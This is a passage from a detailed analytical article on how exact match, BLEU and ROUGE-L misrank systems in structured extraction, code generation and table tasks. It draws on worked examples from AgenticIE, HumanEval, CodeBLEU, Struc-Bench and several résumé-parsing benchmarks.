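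Two of the 12 fields, the declared performance and the signature, contain further fields. The "fixed-schema" evaluation treats each of these two as one long string. The "open-schema" evaluation covers only the fields inside them and compares each one separately. Both evaluations normalise the values, for example by converting them to lower case and stripping punctuation, and then compute exact match, BLEU with NLTK's smoothing method 4, and ROUGE-L with equal weight on precision and recall.

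### How the agent's lead depends on the metric

These are the fixed-schema results for German documents and German requests:

| Metric | GPT-4o-V | GPT-4o | Agent | Agent's lead over GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.387 | 0.430 | 0.583 | 0.153 (36%) |
| BLEU | 0.334 | 0.386 | 0.443 | 0.057 (15%) |
| ROUGE-L | 0.608 | 0.703 | 0.783 | 0.080 (11%) |

The agent gets 7 of the 12 fields in an average record right by exact match, and GPT-4o gets about 5. Over roughly 52 documents, the agent produces about 95 more identical values. Its leads in BLEU and ROUGE-L don't correspond to any number of values. Someone who saw only ROUGE-L would think that both systems do fairly well and that the agent is slightly better.

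The difference matters because the agent is expensive. Across all the experiments, it cost $313 and took almost 20 hours, while GPT-4o cost $18 and took an hour and a half. A company might pay 17 times as much to get a third more values correct, but probably not to raise overlap by a tenth.

BLEU doesn't always make the agent's lead over GPT-4o look smaller. The abstract gives exact-match scores averaged over two tasks, extracting records and answering questions about the documents. The agent scored 0.396 and GPT-4o 0.342, a lead of 16%. With BLEU scores averaged the same way, the lead is 25%, and with ROUGE-L it is about 18%.

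In three settings, all with German documents, the metrics even disagree about which system is best:

| Setting | Metric | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-V | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in English, fixed schema | Exact match | **0.393** | 0.379 | 0.329 |
| | BLEU | 0.324 | 0.296 | **0.347** |
| | ROUGE-L | 0.568 | 0.519 | **0.655** |
| Records in English, open schema | Exact match | 0.143 | 0.136 | **0.352** |
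| | BLEU | 0.099 | 0.102 | **0.158** |
| | ROUGE-L | **0.467** | 0.347 | 0.452 |
| Records in German, open schema | Exact match | **0.371** | 0.298 | 0.367 |
| | BLEU | 0.089 | 0.183 | **0.189** |
| | ROUGE-L | 0.412 | 0.477 | **0.512** |

The first of these comparisons is the cleanest, because every system had to answer the same questions and a missing answer scored 0. GPT-4o gave more answers identical to the reference, but the agent's answers shared more words with it. The documents were in German and the answers had to be in English, so some of the agent's near misses may be good translations that differ from the annotators' wording. If so, ROUGE-L ranks the systems correctly and exact match misranks them, but the average scores aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

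The open-schema rankings are less reliable under any metric. The program compares and averages only the values whose field names the system reproduced exactly. For English records from German documents, the agent matched 63% of the field names and GPT-4o matched 47%, so their averages cover different values. One system wrote "Brutto-Trockenrohdichte" (gross dry density) where the reference name was "Klasse der Brutto-Trockenrohdichte" (class of gross dry density), so the program never compared the two values.

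### Exact matches that seem to score below 1

For records, average BLEU is lower than the exact-match rate in 10 of the 12 fixed-schema results and all 12 open-schema results. For question answering, it is lower in 23 of the 24 results. This is only possible if some exact matches have a BLEU score below 1, because near misses can only add to the average.

The team's description of the scoring procedure rules out a simple explanation, that the two metrics were computed from different sets of values. For each field, one loop normalises the two strings and computes all three scores from them. The program then divides all three totals by the same number. A missing field or an unreadable record counts as 0 on every metric. ROUGE-L is also higher than exact match in all 48 results, as it should be.

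Smoothing is a better candidate, because method 4 in the current NLTK code of Lee and colleagues scores correct values of two or three tokens too low. When both the output and the reference are empty, exact match counts the output as correct, but an NLTK test requires a BLEU score of 0.

The sample annotations contain all of these cases. The AgenticIE team doesn't explain how it split values into tokens, so the following scores assume a split at spaces:

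| Correct value | Field | Tokens | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Notice under the signature | 0 | 0 |
| sa-0008-isoswiss-pdk-a1-210228 | Declaration number | 1 | 1.00 |
| DoP-Nr. 110240002 | Declaration number | 2 | 0.22 |
| Nicht angegeben ("not stated") | Authorised representative | 2 | 0.22 |
| 0.039 W/mK | Thermal conductivity | 2 | 0.22 |
| Wärmedämmstoffe für Gebäude ("thermal insulation for buildings") | Intended use | 3 | 0.58 |
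| Dürrenäsch, 28. Februar 2021 | Place and date of issue | 4 | 1.00 |

In the agent's fixed-schema results for German, exact match is 0.140 higher than BLEU. Each correct two-token value scores 0.78 lower on BLEU than on exact match, so an average record would need at least 2.2 such values among its 7 correct ones to explain the whole gap.

This is a minimum, because it assumes that the wrong values got no BLEU at all. Their average ROUGE-L can be worked out from the published scores:

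$$\frac{0.783 - 0.583}{1 - 0.583} = 0.48$$

If their average BLEU was half that, the number of correct two-token values needed per record rises to 3.7. That seems possible but rather high. The one complete German record among the samples has only one two-token value and one three-token value. A parser that copied this record perfectly would score 1 on exact match and 0.90 on BLEU.

One-token values might account for the rest. NLTK releases from before December 2021 crashed on one-token outputs. If the team used one of those releases and their program recorded a 0 after each crash, the same perfect record would score 0.73, because its declaration number and product code are one token each. However, a 2025 study would normally use a newer release.

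One result is still hard to explain. For German records under the open schema, GPT-4o had an exact-match rate of 0.371 and a BLEU score of 0.089. Even if every other value scored 0, the exact matches averaged at most 0.24 in BLEU. For an average that low under the current code, nearly all the exact matches would have to be empty or exactly two tokens long. But many of the fields hold a single number, such as a length in millimetres, which scores 1 when correct. The 0.089 may be a misprint.

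The most likely explanation for the general pattern is that method 4 underrates short correct values, but this is an inference from averages. The team could check it in a few minutes by scoring every reference against itself. Exact match would be 1 by definition, and any BLEU score below 1 would come from the scoring program.

If the inference is right, it also helps explain why the agent's lead in BLEU is so small. When the agent corrects a two-token value that GPT-4o got wrong, exact match for that field rises by 1, but BLEU rises by at most 0.22.

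### The case for partial credit

The AgenticIE team did not rely on exact match alone because it marks a value wrong when only the format differs, and it gives a long description with one changed word the same 0 as an empty field. They considered exact match essential for identifiers, where one wrong character makes the value useless. They wanted BLEU for fields such as the intended use, where the wording may vary but the technical terms should remain, and ROUGE-L for long fields with several parts.

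The argument is strongest for the two fields with nested contents, the declared performance and the signature. In the complete sample record, the declared performance consists of 12 properties. Under the fixed schema, an exact match requires a system to reproduce all 12 names and values as one identical string, which will almost never happen. Matching the signature is not much easier. The highest exact-match score achievable in practice may therefore be about 10/12, or 0.83, so the agent's 0.583 is better than it looks. Splitting the two fields into their parts, as the open-schema evaluation does, solves most of this problem without an overlap metric.

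For the other fields, partial credit is useful only if harmless differences score higher than serious errors. The next table tests this on values from the team's samples, with punctuation and accented letters replaced by spaces, as in the rouge-score package. Every output in the table scores 0 on exact match. The reference text for the intended-use field is "primarily for the construction of interior walls, exterior walls, cellars, foundations and chimney masonry".

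| Type of value | Reference | Harmless difference | ROUGE-L | Serious error | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | sa-0008-isoswiss-pdk-a1-210228 | "Nr." in front | 0.92 | 210229 at the end | 0.83 |
| Place and date | Dürrenäsch, 28. Februar 2021 | Dürrenäsch, 28.02.2021 | 0.83 | 2012 for 2021 | 0.83 |
| Fire class | Klasse A1 | A1 | 0.67 | Klasse E | 0.50 |
| Address | Sager AG, Dornhügelstrasse 10, CH-5724 Dürrenäsch, Schweiz | No country | 0.95 | House number 16 | 0.91 |
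| Paragraph | The intended use above | "mainly for building interior and exterior walls, cellars, foundations and chimneys" | 0.64 | "not chimney masonry" for "and chimney masonry" | 0.93 |

For the date, the harmless difference and the error get the same score. The harmless difference scores higher for the identifier, the fire class and the address, but no single threshold separates harmless differences from errors in all three fields. A wrong declaration number gets 0.83, while a correct fire class without the word "Klasse" gets 0.67. An engineer wouldn't call "Klasse E" half right when the correct class is A1, because class A1 is for materials that don't contribute to a fire and class E is for materials that burn readily.

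The identifier's score also depends on how normalisation treats hyphens. If it deletes them instead of replacing them with spaces, the whole identifier becomes one token, and the wrong last digit gives a ROUGE-L of 0 instead of 0.83. The ROUGE software documented by Lightning AI lets users supply their own normaliser and tokenizer, so an evaluator could keep identifiers whole, but ROUGE on a single token is equivalent to exact match.

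The paragraph is the only case where the serious error scores higher, but paragraphs are also where partial credit makes the most sense. Negation is a hard test for any metric that counts words. Omissions might be more common. If a system leaves out the chimney masonry and returns "primarily for the construction of interior walls, exterior walls, cellars and foundations", its ROUGE-L is 0.85, while an empty field gets 0. Exact match gives both outputs the same score, although the first includes four of the five uses. ROUGE-L is a crude but reasonable measure for this kind of text, much as it was for the short summaries it was designed to score. Other metrics can also give partial credit and depend less on the exact wording.

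The team's reasons for using three metrics are sound for some fields, but they justify different metrics for different fields. The results average each metric over all 12 fields, so the ROUGE-L score of 0.783 includes declaration numbers, which the team itself thought should match exactly. A table with one row per field would let a reader use exact match for the declaration numbers and ROUGE-L for the intended use.

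Counting the harmless near misses would also help. Roughly 260 values in the agent's German results failed exact match, and someone who reads German could count the correct ones in an afternoon.

### When the reference is wrong

The sample annotations suggest another argument for partial credit, which the team doesn't make. The complete sample record has a German and an English reference for each field, and in four fields the two disagree:

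| Field | English reference | German reference |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration number | …-a1-210228 | …-a1-210229 |
| Product code | …-a1-210228 | …-a1-210229 |
| Assessment system | System 3; System 1 | System 3; System 2 |
| Technical standard | EN 13162:2012 + A1:2015 | EN 13162:2012 + A1:2016 |

The last number in the German version is always one higher than in the English version. Someone may have copied a spreadsheet cell by dragging its corner, which can increase the number by one. The English declaration number is almost certainly correct, because it ends in 210228 and the manufacturer signed the document on 28 February 2021.

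If the English references are correct in all four fields, a parser that copies the German document perfectly gets 0 for exact match on those fields, which make up a third of the record. ROUGE-L gives it between 0.75 and 0.83. Partial credit reduces the penalty from a bad reference, but ROUGE-L would give just as much credit to a parser that got the last digit wrong when the reference was right. Correcting the references is therefore a much better solution.

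This is one record, and such errors may be rare. In another of the team's samples, the declaration number is the same in both languages. But if many German references have this fault, all three systems' true exact-match rates for German are higher than the published ones.

### A study that measured the main task separately

*PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) uses BLEU and ROUGE more carefully, on a different task. It tests how well language models remove personal data from text. The model must replace each name, email address or other personal detail with a label such as [NAME] and leave everything else unchanged.

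The two requirements need different measurements. To see whether the models had masked the right things, Garza and colleagues aligned each output with the reference and counted missed details, unnecessary masks and wrong labels. They did this twice, first accepting any label and then only the correct one. They also computed a leakage score, which is the number of personal tokens left in the output divided by the output's total length. They used BLEU and ROUGE only to check whether the overall text had kept its wording and structure, and stated that these scores did not measure redaction itself.

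The results show why this was sensible. In this table, recall is the share of personal details that the model masked, with any label accepted:

| Model | ROUGE-1 | BLEU | Recall | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned | 0.940 | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.024 |
| DeepSeek-Q1, instruction-tuned | 0.915 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.910 | 0.882 | 0.962 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 0.911 | 0.882 | 0.909 | 0.010 |

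T5 had the highest ROUGE-1 score of all the models in the study, but it missed 17% of the personal details, and its leakage was 12 times that of DeepSeek-Q1. BLEU ranked T5 below the other three. But the two Llama models had the same BLEU score, even though the smaller one missed 9.1% of the details and the larger one 3.8%.

In a typical letter, most words aren't personal data, and a model gets credit for copying them. If it leaves one surname in a letter of 100 words, ROUGE-1 is still about 0.99. ROUGE-1 is appropriate for checking that the rest of the letter was kept. Acceptable outputs also vary much less than in translation, because the unmasked words should match the original.

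The leakage score is divided by the length of the output, so one exposed password counts for less in a long document than in a short one. Garza and colleagues also report two different leakage scores, 0.205 and 0.028, for what appears to be the same model and setup. Recall is easier to interpret because it shows how many details a model missed.

Garza and colleagues made one exception to the separation. They compared the untuned models on BLEU and ROUGE alone, because these models often failed to return a masked sentence in the required format. GPT-4 scored 0.540 on ROUGE-1 without examples and 0.928 when the prompt included similar texts with the personal data already masked. The low first score doesn't measure how much personal data GPT-4 exposed. A model that refused the request would also score low, though it would reveal no personal data, and a model could score quite well by returning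 the letter unchanged, with all the personal data still in it.

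## Program code and tables, where correctness can be checked independently

Program code allows a stricter test of overlap metrics, because a computer can run it. Someone writes tests, each with an input and the result that a correct program must return. A program that fails any test is wrong, however closely its text resembles the reference. A program that passes them all is probably right, although the tests may miss an unusual input. Questions about tables allow a similar check. The answer to "How many plants are in Algeria?" is a number, and an evaluator can mark it right or wrong without counting shared words.

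*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of programming problems. One problem asks for a Python function that adds 1 to every number in a list. The paper's language model, Codex, solved it with `return [i + 1 for i in l]`. The table below uses that line as the reference for two other versions. It also compares two database queries with the constructed reference `SELECT name FROM applicants WHERE years >= 5`, which finds everyone with at least five years of experience. BLEU here counts every symbol as a token and uses smoothing method 3 where needed. ROUGE-L uses the default tokenizer of the rouge-score package.

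| Output | Correct? | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return [i - 1 for i in l]` | No | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| `return [x + 1 for x in l]` | Yes | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| `SELECT name FROM applicants WHERE years > 5` | No | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| `SELECT name FROM applicants WHERE 5 <= years` | Yes | 0.56 | 0.86 |

In both pairs, the wrong output gets the higher score. Renaming `i` to `x` doesn't change what the function does, but it leaves no matching 4-grams. Subtracting instead of adding changes only one token. ROUGE-L detects neither error because the tokenizer deletes plus, minus and comparison signs before scoring.

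Almost any test would catch the wrong function. The wrong query leaves out people with exactly five years of experience, so running it reveals the error only if the test database contains such a person.

*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) suggests that something like BLEU may serve as a first-order metric for generated code and domain-specific queries, but warns that it can't assess whether the code works or its logic is right. This is advice, not a test result, and in the example above, BLEU would favour the wrong query even as a rough first check.

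### Correct and incorrect programs in HumanEval

HumanEval has 164 problems, each with a description of what a function should do and an average of 7.7 tests. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because Codex was trained on public code that already contained solutions to many published exercises. The largest version of Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each.

Chen and colleagues had Codex write 200 programs per problem, ran the tests, and computed each program's BLEU score against the reference solution. For each problem, the scores of programs that passed overlapped considerably with the scores of those that failed, and wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones. They concluded that a higher BLEU score may not mean that a model writes more working code.

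Comparing programs within each problem was a good choice, because if all the problems had been pooled, the overlap might have arisen only because some problems have more standard solutions than others. But the paper plots only four randomly chosen problems and doesn't report how often BLEU scores a wrong program above a correct one. Correct programs may still score higher on average. The experiment also covered only one model, so it doesn't show whether BLEU ranks models in the wrong order.

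Other researchers have since translated HumanEval into more programming languages. *CodeBERTScore* (2023) checks metrics against the test results of programs in Java, C++, Python and JavaScript, where a program gets 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

### CodeBLEU

Before HumanEval existed, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, had tried to fix BLEU for code by adding information about a program's structure. Their metric is a weighted average of four scores:

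$$\text{CodeBLEU} = \alpha \cdot \text{BLEU} + \beta \cdot \text{BLEU}_{weight} + \gamma \cdot \text{Match}_{ast} + \delta \cdot \text{Match}_{df}$$

In their main tests, each weight was 1/4. The first score is ordinary BLEU, and the other three work as follows:

- The weighted match counts single tokens, but gives keywords of the programming language, such as `int` and `return`, five times the weight of other tokens.
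- The syntax match uses a parser, which turns each program into a tree that shows how its parts fit inside one another. CodeBLEU removes the names at the ends of the branches and computes the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate.
- The data-flow match records where each variable gets its value. It replaces the variables' names with numbers, so renaming a variable doesn't matter, and computes the share of the reference's connections that the candidate reproduces.

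Two of Ren and colleagues' examples show why this helps. One candidate converts its result to the wrong type, uses a variable that it hasn't declared, and lacks a closing brace. The other is correct and differs from the reference only in the name of a local variable. BLEU scores them almost equally, at 75.43 and 75.71 out of 100, while CodeBLEU gives them 69.73 and 88.04. In the broken program, 13 of 21 subtrees and two of three data-flow connections match, so its score is

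$$\frac{75.43 + 74.91 + 61.90 + 66.67}{4} = 69.73$$

This is a better ranking, but 70 out of 100 is still a high score for code that won't compile.

Another example is a function that should compute an average and return `y`, but returns `x` instead. Its BLEU score is 95.47 and its syntax match is 100. Only the data-flow match can detect this error, and it makes up a quarter of the CodeBLEU score, so CodeBLEU would be about 73 even if the data-flow match were zero.

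To test the metric, Ren and colleagues asked ten people who knew Java and C# to rate programs from 1 to 5. They then correlated each system's average rating with its scores:

| Task | Systems | BLEU | Exact match | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Java from a description | 4 | 0.967 | 0.912 | 0.977 |
| Translating Java into C# | 4 | 0.940 | 0.968 | 0.970 |
| Fixing bugs in Java | 3 | 0.923 | 0.999 | 0.979 |

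CodeBLEU did better than BLEU on all three tasks, but each correlation was calculated from fewer systems than the five in the original BLEU experiment.

### How large a difference in score has to be

Two years later, in a larger test, *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) compared six metrics with programmers' grades on two collections of Python code. The first, CoNaLa, consists of questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, most of which have one-line answers. Sixteen programmers graded the outputs of five models on 472 questions. Each output received an average of 4.5 grades, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant code) to 4 (code that solves the problem). In the second collection, Hearthstone, the task is to write code that describes a card in a computer game. It has 66 test cards, and four people graded the outputs of two models.

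These are the CoNaLa results, with all scores converted to a scale of 0 to 100. The three TranX models differ in their training and in how they choose among possible answers. The ChrF metric counts shared sequences of one to six characters.

| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-L | ChrF | CodeBLEU | Programmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.4 | 36.5 | 17.5 | 31.0 | 8.7 |
| TranX | 28.6 | 49.2 | 28.3 | 33.0 | 26.7 |
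| TranX, more training data | 31.5 | 51.5 | 31.1 | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| TranX, more data and reranking | 33.1 | 52.8 | 32.7 | 34.3 | 40.1 |
| Codex | 33.0 | 56.5 | 42.8 | 46.6 | 59.9 |

BLEU gave Codex and the best TranX model the same score, though programmers gave Codex 60 and TranX 40. CodeBLEU scored Codex much higher, but gave the baseline and the best TranX model nearly the same score, even though the programmers rated the TranX model more than four times as high as the baseline. ROUGE-L and ChrF ranked all five models in the same order as the programmers did.

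Five models make only ten pairs, too few to show how large a gap in score must be to indicate that one model is better. Evtikhiev and Sokolov therefore built artificial models by replacing 1% to 30% of a real model's outputs with better or worse ones that the programmers had already graded. This gave them about 80 models for CoNaLa and 30 for Hearthstone. For every pair, they checked whether the metric and the programmers agreed on which model was better, if either was.

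The next table gives the percentage of pairs on which they disagreed. The score-gap columns include only pairs with a statistically significant difference on the metric, and a dash means there were no such pairs.

| Metric | CoNaLa, gap of 2–5 points | 5–10 points | Over 10 points | All pairs | Hearthstone, gap of 2–4 points | Over 4 points | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 15.1 | 12.0 | 0.6 | 18.0 | 24.4 | 27.3 | 45.1 |
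| ROUGE-L | 12.0 | 3.7 | 0 | 10.7 | 0 | – | 20.9 |
| ChrF | 16.2 | 2.8 | 0 | 8.5 | 0 | 0 | 28.3 |
| CodeBLEU | 9.4 | 5.8 | 0 | 16.5 | 0 | – | 62.5 |

Evtikhiev and Sokolov wanted a metric to agree with the programmers at least 95% of the time, so they recommend ignoring score gaps of less than five points on CoNaLa and less than two on Hearthstone. These thresholds work for ROUGE-L and ChrF, but their results show that they are far too small for BLEU. On CoNaLa, BLEU reached 95% agreement only when the gap exceeded ten points. On Hearthstone, it was wrong about a quarter of the time even when the gap exceeded four. A researcher who applied the two-point rule to BLEU would often pick a model that the programmers didn't consider better.

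CodeBLEU also compares code structure, but this didn't make it more reliable overall. CoNaLa's one-line answers contain little structure to compare. The Hearthstone programs are longer, yet CodeBLEU's results there differed from the programmers' judgments on more pairs of models than any other metric's did, mainly because its scores for most models weren't significantly different.

The Hearthstone figures deserve less weight than those for CoNaLa because all the artificial models come from two real ones. Those two had BLEU scores of 69.2 and 74.5, but the programmers' grades of 65.5 and 68.2 were too close to separate them reliably. Many of BLEU's errors were probably cases where the scores differed but the programmers saw no difference.

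ROUGE-L did quite well in this study, even though Evtikhiev and Sokolov computed it with rouge-score, whose default tokenizer treats `i + 1` and `i - 1` as identical. This was possible because they compared averages over whole test sets, and a model that writes more of the right names and functions will usually also get more programs right. They didn't test the metrics on individual programs because they considered four or five grades per program too few. In one of their examples, a wrong program got a BLEU score of 48. Asked to join the strings 'a', 'b' and 'c', the baseline model wrote `set(['a','b','b'])`, which neither joins the strings nor copies them correctly.

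The programmers' grades also differ from test results, because a program that doesn't work can still get 3 out of 4. Evtikhiev and Sokolov defend this partial credit. If the task is to remove empty values from a Python dictionary, one output might have an extra bracket and another might only list the dictionary's values. Both fail every test, but a programmer could repair the first in seconds. They add that tests take a lot of work to write, and that weak models may pass too few of them for a useful comparison. These arguments are reasonable if a programmer will read the code, but much less so if another program will run it straight away.

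### Tables that models build from text

Building a table from text is closer to parsing a résumé, because the model has to find facts and put each one in the right place. In *Struc-Bench*, Tang, Zong and colleagues (2023) gave models reports of basketball games and asked for tables of team and player statistics. They also tested tables in LaTeX, a format for documents, and HTML, a format for web pages.

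For the basketball tables, they hired workers online to look for errors in 100 outputs. Only 3% of GPT-3.5's outputs and 9% of GPT-4's were completely correct. On the test set for the same task, the overlap scores were far higher:

| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Outputs without any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57 | 71 | 3% |
| GPT-4 | 68 | 75 | 9% |

The comparison makes the models look worse than they were. The tables averaged about 7 rows and 9 columns, or 64 cells. If errors were independent, a model that filled in 96% of the cells correctly would produce a perfect table only about 7% of the time. GPT-4 may therefore have got most cells right. A cell-by-cell count would have been more useful than its BLEU score or the share of perfect tables, because neither measures how many cells were correct.

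Tang and colleagues thought word overlap was too crude for tables and proposed two replacements, each with separate scores for content and format. For the P-Score, GPT-3.5 rates the similarity of the output and the reference from 0 to 10, once with each table first, and the P-Score averages the two ratings. For the H-Score, a program extracts the cells and compares their text using two string-similarity measures, one based on Levenshtein distance. The H-Score's format score depends on features such as the number of rows and columns.

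Five students then rated 200 outputs on a ten-point scale. These are the correlations between their ratings and the new scores on individual outputs:

| Metric | Content | Format |
|---|---|---|
| P-Score | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| H-Score | 0.11 | 0.30 |

The P-Score for content explains about 28% of the variation in the students' ratings, and the H-Score about 1%. Tang and colleagues report that the P-Score also did better than ROUGE-L and three other general text metrics, but they don't give the other metrics' correlations, so we can't tell how large its advantage was.

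The H-Score's result is surprising because the metric, unlike BLEU, takes the cells into account. One possible reason is that it still gives partial credit within each cell. The numbers 17 and 19 have half their characters in common, but if a player scored 17 points, 19 is wrong. Whatever the reason, a metric designed for tables isn't necessarily a good measure of whether their contents are right.

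BLEU and the P-Score sometimes rank models differently too. On the basketball tables, LLaMA-7B without fine-tuning scored 9.9 on BLEU and GPT-NeoX-20B scored 35.2, but LLaMA-7B had the higher P-Score for content, 4.58 to 3.86. The students' ratings of each model would show which metric was right.

### Short answers about tables

*TABQAWORLD* (Kwok, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable recent evidence for ROUGE on a structured task. Their system answers questions about a table in several steps and chooses at each step whether to view the table as text or as an image. They tested four language models on about 200 questions from each of three datasets, with 13 combinations of table format and planning method, and reported accuracy, ROUGE and BLEU for each combination.

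Kwok and colleagues found that ROUGE followed a similar pattern to accuracy and that BLEU was much less consistent. They attribute BLEU's problems to short reference answers, which BLEU penalises heavily because it relies on exact n-grams. On the MMTU dataset, BLEU was 0.000 in all 52 results, although accuracy ranged from 5% to 82%. On the other two datasets, BLEU stayed below 0.06.

ROUGE was more useful. For Qwen3-VL-8B on the dataset WTQ, the correlation between ROUGE and accuracy over the 13 settings is 0.93. A developer who used ROUGE to choose a setting for that model would have picked the most accurate one. For GPT-5.4 on the same dataset, the correlation is 0.71. On MMTU, it falls to 0.68 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.34 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's accuracy on MMTU was 46% in one setting and 80% in another, but its ROUGE scores were 0.285 and 0.280.

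ROUGE also did much worse at comparing different models than at comparing settings of the same one. These are the results for the complete system:

| Dataset | Metric | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTQ | Accuracy | 0.702 | 0.889 | **0.929** | 0.924 |
| | ROUGE | 0.642 | **0.852** | 0.793 | 0.784 |
| MMQA | Accuracy | 0.538 | 0.767 | 0.782 | **0.787** |
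| | ROUGE | 0.477 | **0.698** | 0.669 | 0.579 |
| MMTU | Accuracy | 0.283 | 0.424 | 0.798 | **0.818** |
| | ROUGE | 0.206 | **0.355** | 0.316 | 0.333 |

On all three datasets, Qwen3-VL-8B has the highest ROUGE score, but both GPT models are more accurate. The differences in accuracy are small on WTQ and MMQA. On MMTU, GPT-5.4 answers almost twice as many questions correctly as Qwen3-VL-8B but gets a slightly lower ROUGE score.

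The models may phrase their answers differently. GPT-5.4's answers on MMTU have an average ROUGE score of 0.333, and 81.8% of them are correct. Even if all the wrong answers scored 0, the correct ones would average only 0.41 (0.333/0.818). Many correct answers must therefore have used different tokens from the reference. Kwok and colleagues list paraphrases, abbreviations and differences in format as general causes of such mismatches. A single model probably phrases its answers similarly across settings, which would explain why ROUGE works better within a model.

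ROUGE might help someone choosing a résumé parser to compare two prompts for the same model, provided that both prompts ask for the same format. But it could easily mislead them about which of two models to buy.

### How much of this applies to a résumé

A program can still be correct after someone renames its variables, reorders independent steps, or replaces a loop with a built-in function, and no simple conversion makes all the correct versions identical. A start date has one correct value, and an evaluator can convert its few common formats to the same string. Low scores for correct outputs are therefore a much smaller problem for dates, phone numbers, and email addresses than for code. Job descriptions are more like code, since a parser can shorten or reword them in many acceptable ways.

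High scores for wrong outputs are as much of a problem with résumés as with code. A wrong year in a résumé lowers the score as little as a wrong operator does in a long function.

The bug-fixing task in Ren and colleagues' study is the closest parallel among the code experiments. A model receives a faulty Java function and has to return the repaired one. Most of the function stays the same, and there is usually only one correct repair. These are the results for the three systems:

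| System | BLEU | Exact match | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 90.4 | 3.0% | 1.4 |
| Transformer | 91.4 | 7.0% | 1.5 |
| Transformer with CodeBERT | 92.8 | 17.6% | 2.0 |

The best system produced almost six times as many exact repairs as the worst, but its BLEU score was only 2.4 points higher. A system that returned the faulty function unchanged would probably also score around 90. Exact match correlated at 0.999 with the ratings, which Ren and colleagues attribute to there being only one correct repair. Three systems are too few to estimate that correlation precisely, but the explanation makes sense, and it applies equally to a table field such as a start date, which also has only one correct value.

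Exact match did less well when the models wrote Java from a description, with a correlation of 0.912 compared with 0.967 for BLEU. Several programs can satisfy the same description, but exact match accepts only one. This is a reason not to use it on job descriptions, or on skills until the evaluator has decided whether "JS" and "JavaScript" count as the same skill.

A correct program can pass a test even if nobody anticipated it, because the test doesn't depend on the wording of the reference solution. Résumé records mostly lack this advantage, since field accuracy depends entirely on the reference record, including any errors in it. A few automatic tests for résumé records need no reference, such as checking that a job's end date isn't earlier than its start date. That test would catch the record with the swapped years, which ROUGE-1 scored as perfect.

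## Scoring each field separately and the faults of that method

Field accuracy is easy to define but takes several steps to compute, and the evaluator makes a choice at each of them:

1. Parse the output, to find out whether it is readable JSON at all.
2. Validate it against the schema, a formal list of the fields a record must have and the type of each value.
3. Align the two records, so that each field and list item has a counterpart in the reference.
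4. Normalise the values, for example by converting all dates to year and month.
5. Compare each pair by a rule that suits the type of value.
6. Report precision, recall and F1 for every field, and the share of records without any error.

Outputs that fail the first two steps should stay in the average with a score of 0. *Beyond Human Labels* (Ling, Zhang et al., 2025) tested 24 models on 2,500 synthetic résumés. It scored the records' structure separately but still used ROUGE-L for the content. Its main table averages ROUGE-L over valid outputs only. With JSON mode, a setting meant to make a model return valid JSON, Llama 3.2 3B's ROUGE-L fell from 0.66 to 0.56, but its share of valid outputs rose from 33% to 77%. If invalid outputs count as 0, JSON mode raises the model's average from 0.22 to 0.43.

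An invalid output may still contain the right values. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on converting 35 PDF documents to JSON. Of the 103 invalid outputs, 31 had an extra comma before a closing bracket, which a more lenient parser would accept. An evaluator should use the same parser as the software that will receive the outputs.

Alignment has to account for nesting. *Structure-BiEval* (2026) points out that an address at the top level of a record means something different from an address inside a user's entry, even if every character is right.

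### Precision, recall and F1

For any field, precision is the share of the returned values that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference values that the parser found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$P = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{returned}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{in reference}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{correct}}{\text{returned} + \text{in reference}}$$

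Suppose the reference skills are Python, SQL and Java, and the parser returns Python, SQL and Docker. It has missed Java and invented Docker. Two of its three skills are correct and it found two of the three reference skills, so precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3. The next table compares this with three other outputs:

| Skills returned | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, SQL, Docker | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
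| Python, SQL | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Python, SQL, Java, Docker | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Java, Python, SQL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When F1 is used to score a list of skills, their order no longer matters. But inventing a skill lowers F1 less than omitting one, so an evaluator who worries about invented skills should look at precision separately.

In a field with a single value, F1 penalizes a wrong value more than an empty field. A wrong start date counts as two errors, an incorrect returned value and a missed reference value, while an empty field counts only as a miss. If a parser gets 90 of 100 dates right and the other ten wrong, its F1 is 0.90. If it leaves those ten empty, its F1 is 0.95. Field accuracy is 0.90 in both cases.

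Ferguson and colleagues also classify the errors. They count an omission when the reference has a value and the output lacks the field, and a hallucination when the reference is explicitly empty and the output has a value. A recruiter would find these two counts more useful than F1, because they show how often the recruiter must look something up and how often the database will contain a false value.

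### Valid records with wrong values

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, published the largest of the recent tests in April 2026. They gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and measured the share of reference values that the model reproduced exactly. Invalid outputs scored 0. These are the best results for each type of source:

| Source | Records | Best model | Exact value accuracy | Valid outputs |
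|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text passages | 5,000 | GLM-4.7 | 83.0% | 97.2% |
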